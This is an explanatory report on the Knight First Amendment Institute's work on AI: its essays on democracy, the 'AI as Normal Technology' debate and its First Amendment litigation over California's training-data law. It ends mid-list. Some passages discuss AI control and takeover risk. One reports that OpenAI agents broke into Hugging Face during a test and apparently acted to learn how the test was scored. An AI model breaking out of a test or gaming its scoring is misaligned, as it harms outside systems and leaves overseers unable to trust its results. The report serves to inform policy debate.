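# Jameel Jaffer and the Knight First Amendment Institute's Work on AI

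## What is the Knight Institute, and how did it come to work on AI?

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is a nonprofit organisation in New York that defends freedom of speech and the press. Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a funder of journalism, founded it in 2016. Its staff bring lawsuits, publish research, argue for policies and run public events. The institute's *Our Mission* describes the setting for this work as "the shifting landscape of the digital age": public debate on privately owned platforms, expanding surveillance, government secrecy, and the personal data that companies hold.

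The founders put up $60 million in equal shares. Part of the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *First Amendment Institute Established at Columbia* (2016), was to support litigation that news organisations might find too costly to bring alone. The early agenda was fairly traditional. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Institute lawyer Alex Abdo talked about defending whistleblowers, and Jameel Jaffer, the director, talked about "structural litigation", meaning suits to change government practices that stifle speech or access to documents. One such practice was requiring people with security clearances, then more than 5 million Americans, to get permission before they speak. By 2025 the Institute was publishing long essays on artificial intelligence, including the much-debated "AI as Normal Technology".

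### The law in brief

The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law" and protects religion, speech, the press, peaceful assembly and the right to petition the government. Courts have long applied it to state and local officials too, but it does not bind private companies. A social network can delete a post, or an AI company can train its chatbot to refuse a question, without violating it. A state law that dictates what either company may publish could well be unconstitutional. Companies can also invoke the amendment themselves, for instance to challenge compelled disclosure (a legal duty to publish information) as forced speech.

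The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) hosted a panel on AI speech at which the moderator read out his wife's reaction to the subject: "But it's not people?" Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that chatbots give people information and sometimes viewpoints, and that some officials will always want to control a medium that does so. She also warned against treating either everything or nothing about a chatbot as speech.

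Judges in such disputes first choose a standard of review, which determines how strong a justification the government must give for the law. Strict scrutiny, which most laws fail, requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The most relaxed standard requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim, so most laws survive it. Lawyers therefore often argue hardest over which standard applies.

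The Knight First Amendment Institute represents clients in court and also files amicus briefs, in which an organisation that is not a party to a case offers the court arguments or information. On 26 October 2026 it sued over President Trump's expulsion of journalists from the White House, on behalf of six people who rely on their reporting, including a historian and a civics teacher. On 12 November it filed an amicus brief supporting a Muslim civil rights group's challenge to a Florida law on "domestic terrorist" organisations. It also filed an amicus brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, a case about a California law on AI training data.

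### Jaffer and his colleagues

Jaffer worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) from 2002 to 2016 and eventually oversaw its work on free speech, privacy, technology, national security and human rights, according to a biography from Sunshine Week, a campaign for open government. Teams he led or co-led forced the Bush administration to release the "torture memos", the legal opinions behind its interrogation programme, and the Obama administration to release the "drone memos" on targeted killing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jameel Jaffer* page also credits him with co-leading the team that made the National Security Agency give up its mass collection of Americans' call records. He played a major part in the ACLU's decision to represent Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the agency's documents.

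Much of that career went into forcing powerful institutions to disclose information. The Institute's work on technology companies has the same aim. It has supported California's training-data law and sued on behalf of technology researchers. In 2026, the Institute announced that the court in that lawsuit had suspended a Trump administration immigration policy.

Jaffer is not the Institute's main voice on AI, though. His recent statements mostly concern government pressure on speech. In an article for the Institute's *Deep Dive* series, he cautioned against assuming that the First Amendment would stop Trump's "pro-censorious agenda", and on 26 October 2026 he called the president's treatment of White House reporters "an attack on the foundations of our democracy". Much of the Institute's work has the same focus. Its *Reconstructing Free Expression* initiative, for example, looks for legal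 and institutional reforms that would make it harder for a government to intimidate people who take part in public debate.

Other people do most of the AI work. Katy Glenn Bass, the research director, began working on free expression in 2014 at PEN America, a writers' organisation, and has since organised several of the Institute's symposia, as Madeline Senate notes in the interview *Who Gets to Speak?* Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is Senior AI Advisor and has had the most influence on the choice of questions. Abdo, deputy litigation director Katie Fallow, and attorneys such as Anna Diakun and Xiangnong (George) Wang handle the court work. Lee Bollinger, who was president of Columbia when the Institute began, chairs its board.

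### From social media to AI agents

The Institute came to AI through social media. Platforms were using machine learning to rank posts long before chatbots became popular. In 2022–23, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a visiting senior research scientist at the Institute, where he studied how those ranking systems amplify some posts over others. The Institute then held a symposium on how generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, affects public discourse.

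The Knight First Amendment Institute then ran a much broader project with Lazar, "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms". Its organisers defined democratic freedoms as the civil and political liberties that democracies protect, plus a basic right to stable and functioning democratic institutions. This definition covers many issues that no First Amendment lawsuit could address, such as unemployment, cyberattacks and the size of technology companies. The organisers wanted to study the risks, the possible remedies and how AI might help democracy.

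The project held its public symposium at Columbia on 10 and 11 April 2025, with Columbia's engineering school as co-sponsor. Panels covered regulation, AI agents, technical safety research, deliberation and the online public sphere. The panel closest to the Knight First Amendment Institute's original work was about alignment techniques, which train a model to avoid outputs its maker does not want. The Institute asked the panel's speakers how to keep companies and the state from controlling what users may say and learn, at a time when politicians were also interfering with research on AI risk.

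The essays from this project express their authors' views, though readers can easily mistake them for the Institute's. The Institute takes its own positions in briefs, press statements and policy papers. Most of the essayists work elsewhere, and they disagree with one another. On the Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, an essay by MH Tessler and colleagues on how AI mediation can improve democratic deliberation appears next to one by Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, who think this line of research starts from a mistaken picture of democracy. The page's labels only partly help readers tell the Institute's work from that of outside scholars, since "Deep Dive" is used for pieces by both the Institute's Nadine Farid Johnson and outside scholars.

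### What the project's authors argue

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) start from the premise that democracies are already in trouble. The number of people living in a democracy fell from 3.9 billion of the world's 7.5 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion of 8.2 billion in 2024. They then introduce the language model agent, a large language model joined to software that lets it take in information, operate other programs and keep a memory. They assume that agents will match competent or expert people at a wide range of tasks but still need people to set those tasks, which was a bolder assumption in 2025 than it is now.

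Such agents, they argue, would make existing problems worse. Job losses would feed the resentment that sustains illiberal parties, as the loss of American factory jobs to China did. Agents posing as people online would back up falsehoods with arguments and sources. Money would flow from workers to technology companies. Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together took in about $2.06 trillion in 2024. Capturing about a sixth of those wages and salaries would double the companies' revenues, and capturing about a third would triple them. Authoritarian governments could use agents to watch the population and identify dissenters.

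Lazar and Cuéllar also see some newer dangers. Civil servants and soldiers can refuse an order or delay carrying it out, but a leader who relied on obedient AI agents would not face that resistance. Agents could also let attackers strike digital infrastructure at far greater scale. Another danger is manipulation by AI companions. Lazar and Cuéllar concede that political advertising changes few minds, but they attribute this to its being one-way. People are much more open to someone whose approval they want, and companions make that kind of relationship easy to manufacture. This is the most speculative step in the essay. There is some evidence that users grow attached to companions, but Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well companions can manipulate them.

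The hopeful half of the essay describes agents that work for citizens: helping them stick to their considered goals, protecting them from surveillance and manipulation, and arguing their case against officials or companies. This requires wide access to capable models, which the authors expect because many companies can train them and prices are falling. But they also expect the market for agents to consolidate, as the market for platforms did, unless governments intervene. They would start by strengthening courts, parliaments, parties and public-service media. They also want immediate limits on surveillance, and transparency rules that make providers of AI companions prove their products neither manipulate nor harm users. Companies would probably challenge such rules under the First Amendment as compelled disclosure.

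Collective decision-making itself is the one thing Lazar and Cuéllar would not hand to agents at all. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result if they can see how it was reached, but ordinary citizens cannot see how a deep learning system reaches its results.

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) criticise research that treats democracy as a matter of choosing citizens by lot and having them reason together. A well-known product of that research is Tessler and colleagues' "Habermas Machine". Participants write down their opinions, a language model drafts statements for the group, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The participants then rank and criticise the drafts, and the system revises them. Farrell and Han think the machine is new and possibly important, but they object to the idea that disinterested conversation could replace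 parties, movements and associations.

Farrell and Han argue that a faction that loses an election hands over power only if it expects a fair chance of winning later. Democracy therefore depends on groups that last, bargain repeatedly and remember, which an assembly that meets once cannot do. Farrell and Han follow the philosopher John Dewey in defining a "public" as people who recognise a shared problem, organise to deal with it, and come to understand their own interests differently along the way.

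Farrell and Han's best example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota that helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate. The year before, the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion. The group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, its Black barbershops and some of its rural members supported the ruling. They credit years of regular negotiation, including a four-hour meeting of organisers every other Monday, with holding the coalition together. They give a similar account of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donor families argued over it for a decade before reaching a compromise most of them could accept.

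This suggests different research questions about AI. Software that tailors a separate message to each group of voters may win an election but leave a coalition whose members have nothing in common. A Habermas Machine might do more good inside a group like ISAIAH than in an assembly of strangers. These are conjectures, and the examples can't test them, because both are successes and AI did not hold either public together. Farrell and Han admit that ISAIAH is unusual, that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise, and that they have exaggerated the contrast with their opponents for clarity. They make a good case that researchers have neglected parties and movements, but how AI affects such groups is still an open question.

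The central claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by University of Washington researchers Feng, McDonald and Zhang, is that how far an agent acts on its own is partly up to whoever builds it. The researchers distinguish autonomy, which is how far developers design an agent to run without its user, from agency, which depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and little agency. To show that autonomy is a choice, the researchers keep the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and change only the user's role.

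| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on request | Runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares out the work with the user | Can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks about direction and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
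| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves, rejects or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Can read the logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. An agent given a new tool would need a new review. They think this would improve companies' safety frameworks, under which companies tend to assess whether a model can complete a dangerous task unaided. An agent that needs only one click of approval to do the same task is hardly safer, particularly when the user has stopped reading what they approve.

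The weakness is in how autonomy would be measured. Feng and colleagues would first run an agent with no help and rate it level 5 if it passes. If it fails, they would add human involvement until it succeeds. But an unskilled agent that never consults anyone would fail the early rounds and get a low autonomy score, even though they set out to keep autonomy separate from skill.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to classify the risk of agents that organisations build in-house. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts it for regulated settings and adds a separate scale for agency, on the grounds that whether a person must approve an action is a different question from whether anyone can undo it.

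Choosing these levels gives developers a form of power over everyone who uses or meets the agent. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, including Lazar, 2025) proposes tracking such power across the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society. It borrows the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of power as a relation, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. For each pair, the index would record A's resources, how A uses them, which of B's actions A can affect and by how much, and what each side gives up in the attempt. For instance, a technology company uses its money and computing power to hire academics and fund their research, and so influences what universities study.

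The index does not exist yet. Kim and colleagues have worked out the concept, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building indices. They recommend settling the rest by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers stabilise. Anonymity matters here because a campaigner might otherwise defer to a company's engineers. Kim and colleagues do not want to equalise power, since governments, for example, ought to have more say over regulation than companies do. There is some tension in their plan, because they admire the Human Development Index for reducing a complicated subject to one figure but hold that no single figure can describe an actor's power. They therefore propose a profile of each actor, a set of scores for each pair and a written report.

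They tentatively conclude that the technology sector is gaining on everyone else, based on cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Lazar and Cuéllar count that availability among the main resources citizens have for building their own agents. The kind of figures the index would collect might show whether it helps the technology sector or citizens more.

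## What does "AI as Normal Technology" argue, and how has it held up?

Like Lazar and Cuéllar, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want wide access to capable models, partly to help people defend against hackers and partly to stop a few companies from dominating. But they expect AI to change society much more slowly than Lazar and Cuéllar do. The Knight Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, and it became the best-known work from the project. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, Narayanan's university.

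"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. The paper describes today's AI as normal, predicts that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommends that governments treat it that way. It opposes the view of AI as almost a separate species that may become superintelligent and escape control. Its forecast is meant as the median outcome, with no probabilities attached.

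Even sympathetic readers have objected to the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman argued in Prospect that it suggests AI behaves in ways people understand, and cited the chatbot Grok, which malfunctioned one day in May 2025, as a counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that powerful technologies usually have unpredictable social effects, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made their disagreement with the superintelligence view clear.

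### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods (such as large language models) from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of a technology through organisations and daily life. Each has its own speed limits. For example, factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

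A survey finding on generative AI shows why "AI as Normal Technology" warns against trusting headline figures. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but most used it rarely. It assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each gain is a quarter of the matching share of hours, which implies that an hour with AI yields about a quarter more output than an hour without it. At that rate, AI would have to assist 40 per cent of all work hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent.

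AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that can't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think high benchmark scores change this picture much. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests whether people can recall and apply memorised knowledge. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and good lawyers may disagree about the right strategy, so this work is much harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the tasks that are easiest to test are the least like professional work.

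The most thorough critique of "AI as Normal Technology" is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. They argue that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may buy software cautiously, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Hours of use may also be a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon.

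Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Companies can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but that doesn't mean people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

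This is a good answer about doctors, but it does not address AI companies, the adopters who matter most to Alexander and his colleagues. These companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If AI speeds up their research, slow adoption in hospitals won't hold it back. When AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still, this is known as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the models. Self-driving cars, for instance, took two decades of cautious road testing, while the chess program AlphaZero taught itself in hours. Alexander and his colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a program that learned as efficiently as a person might need far less road time. Neither side can settle the dispute by analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge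 that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always used tools to increase. They expect AI's capabilities to grow indefinitely, and argue that we can stay safe by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence doubt that this is possible and concentrate on giving AI the right goals.

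Much of the essay's second part lists ways to do this, many borrowed from older fields of engineering. Operators can audit a system before use, monitor it, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because either reviewers would start approving things without looking or a less careful competitor would win. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

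All this depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who have AI tools of their own. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that this comparison credits people with every improvement in AI. It cites the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, who argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case in which fast calculation is decisive. They argue that in forecasting, a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract nearly all the useful information available.

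Alexander and his colleagues accept that control can work while AI is roughly as capable as people. They compare relying on control against a much more capable AI to relying on ordinary internet security when a national intelligence agency is after you. Spy agencies have good computer security but still have to worry about whether their staff are loyal.

The two camps later agreed on more than either had expected. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote AI 2027 called alignment unsolved and advised people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems. They still disagree about whether control can keep working as AI becomes superhuman.

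### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave preventing accidents mainly to the companies that build and use AI, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They also treat arms races as a familiar problem. Meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome was worse in social media, because social harms are much harder to trace to a product than crashes are.

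"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI. This is a serious gap, as Alexander and his colleagues point out, because armed forces rely on the same companies as everyone else. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. A government in a military race may be unwilling to slow its own AI industry even when doing so would be safer.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies can train a model to refuse every harmful request. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords. They put more trust in spam filters, secure browsers and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the message.

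"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues something its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk. The term means that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the matter. It contrasts this with nuclear war, because no measurement will tell us whether one is coming. It also predicts that organisations will test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early.

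Alexander and his colleagues reject the distinction, pointing out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40. They add that in early 2020 some people dismissed a pandemic as too uncertain to prepare for. Their best point is that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent, because they worry more about inequality, surveillance and loss of social trust than about misalignment, yet nobody has a precise model of AI's effect on social trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying that the camps would only talk past each other. The objection still holds, though it weakens their ranking of the risks more than it weakens the case for the defences they recommend.

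### Resilience or nonproliferation

Since experts will probably keep disagreeing about catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that most people can accept and that do little harm if their assumptions turn out wrong. They propose building resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Most of their recommendations, including a stronger free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, would help under either view of AI. They also cautiously recommend some policies that would make a superintelligence harder to contain, such as encouraging open models and having several regulators, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

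Nonproliferation means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They think it would also concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products at once, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that none of these objections applies to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

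Alexander and his colleagues doubt that a more dispersed industry would be easier to protect. They argue that a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They add that most safety proposals exempt open-source projects and target the largest companies, which they expect to build dangerous systems first.

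The journalist Derek Thompson reopened the debate over the essay in May 2026 with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He called the essay one of the wisest pieces on AI and found that the economic data fitted it. He was less convinced about safety, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers fail to foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary regulation that keeps some products off the market.

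Kapoor and Narayanan answered on 21 May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which the Institute also published. They gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of expected harm rather than demonstrated harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
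- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They see export controls on chips as modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models may be released would be far more drastic, and they fear it would become permanent, since AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses. They compare such a system to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Encryption later became the basis of online banking.

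The sequel also corrects a common misreading by explaining that the argument about slow diffusion concerned jobs and growth. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals, because a company has to retrain staff and reorganise work before it benefits from AI, while an attacker can use a new capability at once. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each capability, and on how well defenders have prepared.

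Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software has been finding security flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Its developers made it freely available, and defenders gained most because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think defenders will automatically gain most from AI too. Attackers had the advantage for a while when the first internet worms spread, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They want AI-assisted security testing for such places, and rewards for experts who report flaws.

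They make a similar argument about biological weapons. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. *AI is not normal technology* treats biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk because AI would only have to make weapons easier to design, without any system going rogue. Screening would help against many such attackers but much less against states, which have their own laboratories.

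The sequel's argument against restrictions is weakest on timing. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can give defenders only that much extra time. They also admit that American governments have done little to build resilience, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. But a few months matter more when defenders are unprepared. The sequel makes a good case against relying on restrictions permanently and a weaker one against using them to gain time, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede may help in the short run.

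### The evidence by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Outsiders can check both predictions.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not clearly outperform skilled teams of human forecasters. That prediction still held in May 2026, though only narrowly. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures cited in *AI is not normal technology*, language models had passed the median member of the public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 per cent. The institute's trend line showed the models catching up by mid-2027, which would not refute the prediction unless they then took a clear lead over skilled teams.

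The prediction about persuading people to harm their own interests remains largely untested. The same response cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, out-argued people in most one-on-one debates, but people don't harm their own interests by changing their opinion in a debate. The response also lists suicides linked to chatbots. Those cases are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but they don't show whether a skilled human manipulator would have been more or less persuasive.

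Another forecast was wrong by more than two years, at least in mathematics. In the Asterisk statement, both camps expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. These proofs also weaken the essay's suggestion that AI will far surpass people at relatively few intellectual tasks. They are less relevant to drug testing or economic policy, where new knowledge requires slow experiments on people.

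The joint statement also described AI short of human level as unable to work alone for long periods. Six months later, in their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916, because Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

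The original essay's claims about software have held up worst. It described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI has therefore diffused quickly in the area where Alexander and his colleagues said it would matter most. This does not yet amount to recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan now treats as the main exception to the framework. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds unless a discontinuity of that kind occurs.

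Security incidents in 2026 bear on the essay's claims about control. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and models from other companies also entered outside systems during tests. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, considers talk of rogue artificial minds misleading but names the Hugging Face break-in as one of two events that made safety the dominant topic in AI policy that September. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise when organisations deploy it, not while they develop it, but these systems did harm while still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected agents that single-mindedly pursue a score to be more ineffective than dangerous, but METR, an independent evaluator, found that the OpenAI agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. In the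 essay's favour, it recommends better isolation and tighter access limits, which are obvious remedies.

The best evidence for the essay comes from jobs and growth. When Thompson wrote in May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace. In November the technology scholar Lee Vinsel described people's adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring, in a talk called *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). This evidence supports the account of slow diffusion, but it does not favour the essay over *AI 2027*, which also predicts that AI will spread gradually through the economy until it can do virtually everything people can.

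## What does the Institute say about AI speech, platforms and disclosure laws?

The Institute developed many of its views on technology companies in court cases about social media. Broadly, it holds that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to publish, but that governments can still require technology companies to tell the public more about their products.

### Platforms

In July 2017 the Institute sued President Trump on behalf of seven people he had blocked on Twitter after they criticised him. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that the replies beneath his posts were a public forum, a space the government opens for speech, so he could not block people for their opinions. An appeals court agreed in 2019. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling in 2021 because Trump had left office, so the ruling no longer binds other courts.

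The First Amendment applied in the Institute's lawsuit because the defendant was a public official. It did not apply when Twitter, a private company, banned Trump in January 2021. Florida and Texas responded to bans of this kind with laws that limited how large platforms could remove posts and users. Trade groups for the platforms challenged both laws, and the cases reached the Supreme Court as *Moody v. NetChoice*.

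The Institute filed a brief supporting neither side. It argued that the First Amendment protects content moderation as a form of editorial judgment, but urged the Court not to rule out all regulation of platforms. In July 2024 the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinion.

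Disclosure laws are harder to classify because they don't restrict what a company publishes but require it to say something it would rather not. The Institute is now defending one such law against an AI company.

### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has applied since 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022. It lists 12 topics, which fall roughly into four groups:

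- where the data came from, who owns it, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- what kinds of data there are and how much, when the developer collected the data and when it first used them
- whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- what the data are for, how the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data

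Developers can give the amount of data as a range. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence are exempt. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

The summaries give the public a little information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who suspects xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on her drawings might find a dataset's name and collection dates. She would not get a searchable list of works. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad sources such as public material, partners, users and human trainers.

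### xAI's case against the law

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) made three arguments for a court order to stop California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued.

xAI first argued that the law forced it to speak. The First Amendment protects the choice of what not to say, and the Supreme Court has applied this to facts as well as opinions. xAI therefore argued for strict scrutiny. It also accused California of favouring some viewpoints, citing the law's exemptions and a legislative analysis of the bill that discussed finding biased data. xAI quoted *Moody* to support its claim that California was trying to influence what Grok says by making the company disclose Grok's training data.

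xAI's second argument was about trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. xAI said it competes by finding good data that its rivals are not using, so publishing its sources would destroy their value. It began building its models in 2023, before the bill was introduced. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the law's retroactive reach could help the company, because courts ask whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the secret. But he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts summaries that general, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal more.

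Finally, xAI called the law too vague to obey. AB 2013 does not define "dataset", and its list of topics is open-ended. xAI's lawyers said they could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. The remark about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the text of the law is aimed at changing what models say. In response to the claim that the law was vague, the judge noted that xAI had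 used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

He was also unimpressed by the company's evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on the First Amendment, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He added that further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

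### The Zauderer test

The Institute filed an amicus brief in the appeal on 22 July 2026, asking for a more relaxed standard of review than the one Bernal had used. Courts call the more relaxed standard *Zauderer*, after a 1985 case in which Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

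Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the requirements, which a court can take in order:

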